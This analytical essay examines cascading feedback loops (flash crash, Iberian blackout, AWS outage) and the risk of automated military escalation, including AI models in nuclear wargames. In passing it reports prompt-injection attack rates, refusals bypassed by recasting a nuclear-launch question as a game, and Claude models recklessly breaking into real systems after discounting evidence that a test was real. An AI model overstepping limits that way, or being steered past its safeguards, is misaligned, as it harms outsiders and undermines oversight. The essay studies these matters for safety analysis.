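The gain of a loop is the ratio of each response to the disturbance that caused it. If the original disturbance has size d and the gain is g, round n has size d × gⁿ. When g is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total approaches d/(1 − g), which is 200 factories in the calmer loop. When g is above 1, the rounds keep growing until somebody breaks the loop or no open valves remain. Even a gain slightly below 1 can greatly increase the damage. At 0.9, the total is ten times the original fault.

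The gain of 1.5 is the combined effect of 150 valves, each of which adds only 1% to the original disturbance when it closes in the first round. The harm arises because the valves all respond to the same pressure and have nearly the same limit. If the factories had spread their limits more widely, fewer valves would close in each round. Testing one controller in a simulator would not reveal this loop. An engineer could feed it a false pressure reading and see the valve close as it should, but closing a simulated valve does not change the pressure in the main.

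The gain also varies from day to day. When the pressure is low, the same fault might close no other valves. The factories could run this way for years and then have a gain above 1 on a day when the pressure is already near their limits.

When two parties respond to each other, their gains multiply. If one answers every action with one 1.5 times as large, and the other with one 0.8 times as large, each full exchange multiplies the size of the actions by 1.2. The dispute grows even though the second party always does less than was done to it. It would shrink only if the second party's responses were less than two-thirds the size of the actions they answered.

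### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

The staffs of the two main American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated this crash together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*. At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

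Tying sales to volume usually stops a large seller from swamping the market. But volume measures how many contracts change hands, not how many people want to own them. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

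A simplified calculation shows when such a loop grows. Suppose the program sells 100 contracts and each changes hands ten times within a minute, counting the first sale. The program then sells 9% of that volume of 1,000, or 90 contracts, in the next minute. If each contract changes hands fifteen times instead, the volume is 1,500 and the program sells 135. Its sales grow from one minute to the next when each contract trades more than about eleven times, because 9% of eleven is about 1. The regulators found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

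The futures stopped falling at 2:45 p.m., after another automatic response. In testimony that May, CME Group, which runs the exchange, said its system had paused trading for five seconds to let more buyers and sellers come in. The market reopened at about 1,056.50 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. Buy orders apparently arrived during the pause, while nobody could sell, though five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and many individual shares, which the pause did not cover, kept falling for several minutes.

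Accounts differ on how much to blame high-frequency traders. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's essay *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, calls these traders' algorithms the primary drivers of the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded the same way as on the three previous days. According to the study, long-term sellers briefly far outnumbered long-term buyers, until other traders bought the contracts at a very large discount.

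The study has the better evidence about what started the fall, but it does not rule out that the fast traders made it worse. A program that passes contracts on quickly can be harmless until a seller who reacts to volume enters the market.

### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

A cascade cut off electricity to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report less than a year later, in March 2026. Its panel of 49 experts came from grid operators and regulators, and the two who led it worked for operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel concluded that many factors had combined to cause the first European blackout driven by excessively high voltage.

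Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. Most large wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage. When a plant cut its output, it absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. If the voltage rose too far, plants disconnected to protect their equipment and absorbed nothing. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes the result as fast positive feedback.

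The grid was already vulnerable that day. In the half-hour before the collapse, power had twice begun to oscillate across the network. Operators in Spain and France stopped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines lightly loaded, which pushed the voltage up. The voltage was still within the permitted range when the last sequence began. The times below come from ENTSO-E's slides for the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

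| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by 208 MW; the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces start to disconnect, losing 928 MW in about a second |
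| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The three large losses grew successively larger, and the gap between them shrank from 19 seconds to about one. This pattern is consistent with a loop gain above 1, but the figures don't give the gain directly, because the size of each loss also depended on where particular plants were and how their owners had set them.

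Rooftop solar panels probably added to the loop. Data from two manufacturers showed that household systems tended to disconnect as the voltage on the main network rose. Each system was too small for the grid operators to monitor or control, but many were reacting to the same rise at once.

Some of the disconnections were not sensible even when considered individually. Plants have good reason to disconnect at some point because high voltage can damage them, but the panel found that some disconnected below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and that some did so instantly, without waiting for a brief spike to pass. The rules also left little margin between the voltage allowed on the network and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while some plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts and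 others up to 440.

Official incident categories also suited slower events. According to a passage of the report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post, the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down Spain's grid did not qualify as one.

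Shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, could have helped break the loop, but Spanish operators had to switch them on and off by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations had pulled the voltage down, and the automatic disconnections that then raised the voltage left them no time to reconnect it. The panel recommended making the reactors automatic too. More predelegation would probably have helped in this case, if applied to the right equipment.

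The grid's existing automatic defences did not stop the blackout in Spain and Portugal. When there is too little generation, the frequency of the current falls, and these defences cut off some consumers to restore the balance. Power Magazine reports that they worked as designed, but the original problem was high voltage. Cutting off consumers also disconnected equipment that absorbs reactive power, which helps hold voltage down. ENTSO-E includes the loss of that absorption among the last steps of the collapse. In simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the blackout. Adding more heavy rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

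### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, undid each other's work. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the program installs lists of the internet addresses that other systems use to find DynamoDB, a database service. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but it was so delayed that by the time it installed the list, it replaced a much newer one from the second copy. The second copy then deleted lists that were far out of date, as it always did after an update, including the one the slow copy had just installed. This left DynamoDB with no addresses. Engineers had to repair the fault because the automation could not.

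Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the recovery created another loop. A separate AWS system manages the physical servers and holds a temporary lease on each one. Many leases had expired during the night. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines to empty the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had restored all its leases.

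The third problem involved load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers. A separate system regularly checks whether the equipment is healthy and takes anything that fails out of service. That morning it produced a cascade:

1. The health-check system put new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived.
2. Some checks failed although the equipment they were testing was healthy. Later checks succeeded, and then others failed.
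3. Each failure took equipment out of service, and the next success brought it back.
4. The constant changes put more load on the health-check system, which slowed down.
5. The delays set off an automatic failover, which stopped sending traffic to equipment in whole groups of data centres.
6. Where too little capacity remained, customers' connections failed.

Removing a broken server protects customers as long as the other servers can carry its traffic. But if many servers seem to break at once, removing them all can do more harm than leaving them in place, and the most likely cause may be a fault in the health check. The failed health checks at AWS had a common cause, but the automation treated each one as a separate server problem.

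AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, a safety feature, and the healthy equipment returned to service and the connection errors stopped. They turned the failover back on that afternoon. The engineers could take almost three hours to end the incident because the cascade left most of the equipment intact. The Iberian grid's operators had less than a minute to act after the first large disconnection.

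Afterwards AWS said it was adding a "velocity control" that caps how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. The cap limits the harm from acting on the checks when they are wrong, but doesn't make them more accurate. AWS also disabled the address-list automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and planned to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue in the system that distributes network settings.

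### Could a war start this way?

The exchange could pause all trading in the futures, and AWS owned every part of its loop. The Iberian grid had many owners, and nobody could stop their equipment from disconnecting. Two hostile countries would be worse off than any of these, because they have no common operator and each wants the other to lose.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, compared markets and battlefields in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Armed forces have good reason to build machines that react faster than people, but if opposing machines react to each other, a small clash could grow before anyone understands it, much as prices fell in the 2010 flash crash. Scharre called this a "flash war" and pointed out that nobody can halt a battle the way regulators can halt trading in a stock. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours,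 he posed the idea as a question rather than a prediction.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argue that escalating may be the best immediate move for each of two opposing systems built to win battles, although both countries would be better off if neither escalated. They doubt that human approval would prevent this. In their example, an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, a narrow strip of Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. The commander has minutes to choose and no practical way to verify the warning. They suggest a treaty under which both sides' systems would pause if fighting grew too quickly, but acknowledge that an aggressor might exploit the pause.

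Suppose two countries intend to answer every attack with an equal one, but each overestimates the harm it has suffered by 10%. Each full exchange then makes the attacks 21% larger, and after ten exchanges they are almost seven times as large as at the start. Speed matters because the two governments have ten days to notice and talk if each exchange takes a day, but only ten seconds if each takes a second.

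Automation shortens some kinds of exchange much more than others. When a missile takes half an hour to arrive, launching it in reply after one second instead of two minutes changes little. Runaway exchanges are a greater risk in cyberattacks, jamming and close-range fights, because the human decision is often the slowest step.

Nobody has documented a flash war, and the idea that armed forces could behave this way is an inference from the three real cascades above. Some of the best-known descriptions are openly fictional. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined looking back on a "flash war" in which American and Chinese leaders authorised a limited nuclear exchange on May 17, 2024. Even in their story, people gave the order, and neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. AI models have also played national leaders in simulated crises, but these involved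 no real forces.

Some of the conditions for a cascade exist. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), many drones and other weapons can already engage targets fully automatically. But a cascade also needs an opponent who responds. When American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, the mistakes went no further because nobody fired back.

Some evidence suggests that machines can also calm a conflict. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems* describes research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who used wargames and surveys to compare how military decision-makers respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. They tended to retaliate less aggressively for the drone. In a loop of retaliation, that would make each response weaker relative to the attack that prompted it. But people chose the retaliation in these studies, and an automatic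 system would retaliate less for a drone only if someone had programmed it to. Commanders may also send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a crew, which could produce more clashes.

### MonsterMind and the forged attack

The best-known report of a system for automatic retaliation concerns MonsterMind, an American cyber programme that Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, described to Wired magazine in August 2014. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the central passage. MonsterMind would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack and stop the attack from entering the country, as other programs had done for decades, but it would then also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

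The evidence for this is thin. It rests on Snowden's account of an unfinished programme, which The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes as "in the works". In a second Wired article, Zetter (2014) called the details scant and wrote only that the system *could* be used for retaliatory strikes. The NSA declined to discuss it. No public record shows that the agency completed the programme or used it to strike back.

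Snowden's objection to MonsterMind holds whether or not the programme was ever finished. A computer only has to recognise hostile traffic to block it, but to strike back it also has to know who sent it. Attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries, and they can do so to put the blame on someone else. Reuters' *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden* (2014) gives Snowden's example of a person in China who makes an attack seem to come from Russia, so that the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Tracing the real source can take far longer than the attack. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction in advance would be impractical and probably unconstitutional, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

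Forging the source of an attack is especially dangerous if both the country attacked and the country blamed retaliate automatically. Suppose country C attacks country A through computers in country B. A's system misidentifies B as the attacker and strikes it. B's system correctly detects an attack from A and strikes back, and A's system then correctly detects an attack from B. After the first mistake, more accurate sensors would not end the exchange, because they would correctly confirm each new attack.

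A country that can block a cyberattack usually gains little by retaliating within the same second, and it may do very great harm if it strikes the wrong country. The earlier rule for waiting therefore favours blocking at once and leaving the counterstrike to people who have had time to investigate. The decision is harder when blocking fails and only disabling the computers used in the attack would stop the damage, but even then the attacker may have hijacked those computers from a hospital.

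Governments seem to have reached a similar conclusion about retaliation in general. Armed forces let machines fire at incoming missiles, but as far as outsiders know, states have so far left the decision to strike back at another country to humans. The Soviet Perimeter system came closest to an exception, but the leadership still had to switch it on. A flash war would therefore require governments to hand over a decision they have chosen to keep, whereas trading firms had handed theirs to computers well before 2010.

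This is a good reply to claims that a flash war is imminent, but it is weaker as a prediction. The public learned of MonsterMind only because Snowden disclosed it, so there could be other secret programmes like it. Governments might also change their minds if a rival automated first and they feared responding too slowly. Even if a leader still made the final decision, a machine might identify the attacker and propose a counterstrike, leaving the leader two minutes to approve it. The leader would then have little chance of noticing if the attack had come from somewhere else.

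## Can current AI models judge when to act?

A government that requires humans to decide whether to retaliate may still use a machine, quite possibly a trained model, to identify the attacker. In an automatic response, a model can classify the event or decide what to do about it. Current models often classify well in familiar conditions. The evidence that they can reliably choose a drastic response is much weaker, because their choices can change with small differences in wording or from one run to the next.

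Nobody can predict a trained model's behaviour just by inspecting it, so its owner has to rely on test results. These can mislead if the model's confidence is wrong, if the real event differs from the tests, or if somebody tampers with the inputs.

### When the model is 99% sure

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the alarms it rates as 90% likely to be real should be real.

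The hypothetical air-defence battery described earlier should fire without checking only if the chance that a track is a missile is above 98.4%. Suppose a model rates 100 radar tracks as 99% likely to be missiles, and any that are not missiles are airliners carrying 150 people each. If the model is well calibrated, about one track is an airliner. If only 80% of the tracks it rates this way are missiles, about 20 are airliners, and the battery kills about 3,000 people while following its firing rule.

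A model that is well calibrated in tests can also lose its calibration in service. Suppose engineers train one on equal numbers of missiles and airliners. A score of 90% then means that a missile is nine times as likely as an airliner to produce the radar data. If the battery's radar actually picks up 999 airliners for every missile, the chance that the same data came from a missile is 9 in 1,008, or less than 1%. The engineers can correct for this only if they know the real base rate.

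Checking calibration takes many cases. To tell whether alarms scored at 99% are right 99% of the time rather than 98.4%, the battery's owner would need to investigate more than a thousand of them.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested language models on very hard academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o got about 3% right, and its confidence typically exceeded its accuracy by about 90 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem because its organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, and newer models answer far more of them correctly. But it shows that a model can be almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

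*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a September request from the Pentagon for software that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data into "confidence-scored alerts". The alerts would go to human analysts or directly into automated systems within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Contractors have to show large improvements in speed and accuracy. For the automated uses, they should also have to show that the confidence scores are calibrated, including when an enemy is jamming the sensors.

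### Unfamiliar and misleading inputs

A typical classifier divides its confidence among the labels it learned in training. If those labels are "missile" and "airliner", it has to label a weather balloon as one or the other. It may label the balloon a missile with 99% confidence because the balloon looks slightly more like a missile on the features it learned to use.

Language models have a related weakness. They repeat a familiar story when the facts have changed. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model advising on a real crisis might make the same mistake if the crisis began like a famous one and then took a different course.

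An adversary can also write inputs to steer the model. In August 2025, when Anthropic began testing a version of its Claude model that could operate a web browser, it reported that hidden instructions in web pages and emails made the model do something harmful in 23.6% of attacks without new defences and 11.2% with them. Defences have improved since, but an attacker can try many times. If a model reads intercepted messages or public posts to decide whether an attack is under way, the attacker may have written some of them.

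A change of wording can remove a safeguard even when no one is trying to bypass it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a decision about launching nuclear weapons. Several refused to answer when asked directly, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. An operator who saw only a model's refusals might wrongly conclude that it would never recommend a launch.

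### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how models choose a response by having them play leaders in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method of the best-known early study, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). Eight copies of a model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. The simulations began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

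All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some. Those models are now several generations old.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers. The games lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn worked as follows:

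1. Each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move.
2. It announced an intention, which did not have to be true.
3. It chose an action from 30 options, running from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the opponent's choice.
4. Occasionally, the game replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident. Only the player who had the accident knew about it.

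In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the opponent's homeland.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
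| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both through the accident rule) |

Eight of the options ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because automatic responses are meant for situations with little time. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

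The models also misjudged opponents whose behaviour changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that its opponent would stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini's forecast fitted GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour, but an enemy planning a surprise attack would want to appear restrained beforehand.

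### A larger test with different results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

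In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) to 23% (GLM, also Chinese). Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

These results look far more peaceful than Payne's, partly because Payne's games gave the models more chances to escalate. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. That is well below the 95% in Payne's study, so the game itself or the particular models must account for the rest. Still, a low rate per decision can add up to a high risk if a system makes many decisions during a crisis.

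Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An operator who asked once would not know whether the answer was typical.

Asking a model the same question several times and acting only on a unanimous answer would filter out some of this randomness, but it would not correct a consistent bias. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise but wrong weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

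Small changes to the question sometimes affected the answers too. Adding one sentence that said the country's survival was at stake and another that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8.3 percentage points. These additions had no significant effect on five of the eight models. The choice of country had a larger effect. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

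The models could not ask for more information, a limitation that is especially important for automatic responses because asking is often the best reaction to a doubtful alarm. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. When they chose it, across all the topics, they tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The main test therefore measured which action a model prefers when it has to pick one, and provides little evidence of whether it can judge when to wait.

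### Does a game predict a real decision?

Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between AI models show how models behave in games but reveal little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, given their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

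League and Dawson instead suspect the design of Payne's games. They had AI players run a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, both in the original version and in one where Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave Red an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson do not know which difference between the games mattered.

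*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* also suggests that the set-up matters. It reused Rivera and colleagues' design and found that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation.

A comparison with people would help. *Human vs. Machine* compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran their own scenarios with people. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons often in Payne's games, because nobody really dies and one side has to win.

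Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The 95% figure is therefore not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. This is only partly reassuring if explicit goals and deadlines cause the escalation, because a military system would probably have both.

The objection also assumes that a model will recognise when a situation is real and behave differently. Some models have failed to recognise this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real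 and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

People made the first mistake by giving the models false information about where they were. The models then had evidence against that information but carried on. If there are signs that a supposed exercise is real, an automatic response system should instead stop until someone has checked.

### The Chinese ship

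The models in those tests acted by themselves, but in another episode in 2026, a model only produced analysis, and people nearly acted on it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

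Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how CNN's sources described the sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
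4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and found the error.

The officials then called off the operation. CNN's account doesn't identify them or explain what made them look again. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding.

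The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), Central Command, which oversees US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either.

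People approved each step, so this was not an automatic response. They also seem to have had enough time, since a cargo ship moves slowly and the military was able to prepare a boarding party and launch aircraft. The check that stopped the operation could probably have happened before any of that.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Someone reading a chatbot's answer might have asked how it knew what was in the containers, but the finished report looked as though an experienced analyst had already asked that. Schuler adds that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

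Even a much better model would have the base rate problem. If it wrongly flagged one cargo manifest in a thousand, it would produce about ten false reports of weapons components in 10,000 manifests, and perhaps no true ones.

### AI as a check on alarms

AI can also help prevent false alarms, and in some kinds of detection, people using it already do better than people without it. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists using AI or by pairs of radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs, and gave no more false alarms.

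Medical screening suits AI unusually well because hospitals have many confirmed examples to train on, and doctors eventually learn whether most of the results were right. A missile warning system has very few real attacks to learn from, but it has plenty of harmless events, which a model can learn to recognise.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to use AI in nuclear warning while leaving the decision to people. In 2024, Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was developing software that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault. Detecting faults could be especially useful because broken equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms.

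The case for checking is also stronger when the check is fast. In the air-defence example, spending half a minute on flight plans and radio calls led to an average of two more deaths if the target was a missile. If a model could do the same check equally well in a second, the delay would cause almost no deaths. The battery should then fire without checking only if the chance of a missile was above about 99.7%, instead of 98.4%.

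Like a second sensor, the check adds little unless it uses different evidence from the alarm. Agahi also points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context the model may not have.

A checking model can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack. This is a good reason to let it add a warning to an alarm but not delete the alarm. The people who receive the warning may still trust it too much, a problem called automation bias.

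### What developers tell their models to do

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that the model often cannot verify who it is talking to or understand the wider situation, and may therefore need to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high. Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. Anthropic also notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set by training, so their mistakes are highly correlated and can compound. One copy's approval is therefore a weak check on another's decision.

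Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

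Both companies prefer a model that stops or asks to one that takes drastic action on incomplete evidence. But written rules do not guarantee that a model will behave this way. The break-ins that Anthropic assessed came to light after it had published its constitution, although the constitution covers only its general-access models. A military customer might also want a model with different instructions.

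Stopping to ask for confirmation is a sensible default for a software agent, since an unfinished task usually does little harm. It is harder to apply to missile defence, where waiting for an answer can mean missing the only chance to intercept. An operator who wants a model to act in those few seconds has to remove the pause that the developers designed their rules to protect.

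## How much does a human check add when time is short?

A pause for human confirmation helps only if the person can tell a false alarm from a real event before the pause ends. Officers did this in several nuclear false alarms, mostly because they could see evidence that contradicted the warning. In other cases, people had correct data and several minutes to use it but still decided wrongly.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

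On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that the missiles on the screens came from software that simulated an attack for a test. Nobody could later reproduce how it had reached the live displays. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The satellites and radars had detected no launches, and press reports at the time said it took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false.

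The false alarm of June 3, 1980, is better documented. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timing.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
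| 12 | The Pentagon's screen starts to show 200 |
| 32 | Officers end the conference assessing the threat |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, as Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. The sensors showed no missiles, the missile counts jumped around in a way they wouldn't in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. A faulty chip had caused the error. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

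Most of this did not require unusual insight. Some sensors sent their data to SAC directly as well as through NORAD, so the officers could compare two sources, and a computer could have done the same. The Pentagon soon made this check a rule. According to its talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would no longer prepare its aircraft until NORAD expressed enough confidence in a warning or direct sensor data arrived. Recognising that the pattern didn't look like an attack would have been harder to automate.

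SAC had started the engines without waiting for this check. Brown told Carter that SAC did so even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Crews could switch the engines off, so the human check mattered most for irreversible decisions.

Officials away from the command posts had less information. In October 1979, a falling rocket body registered on radar as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, at four in the morning. He had no way to look at the radar data. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

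In a more famous story, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with news of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was reportedly a minute away from calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, so the details are uncertain.

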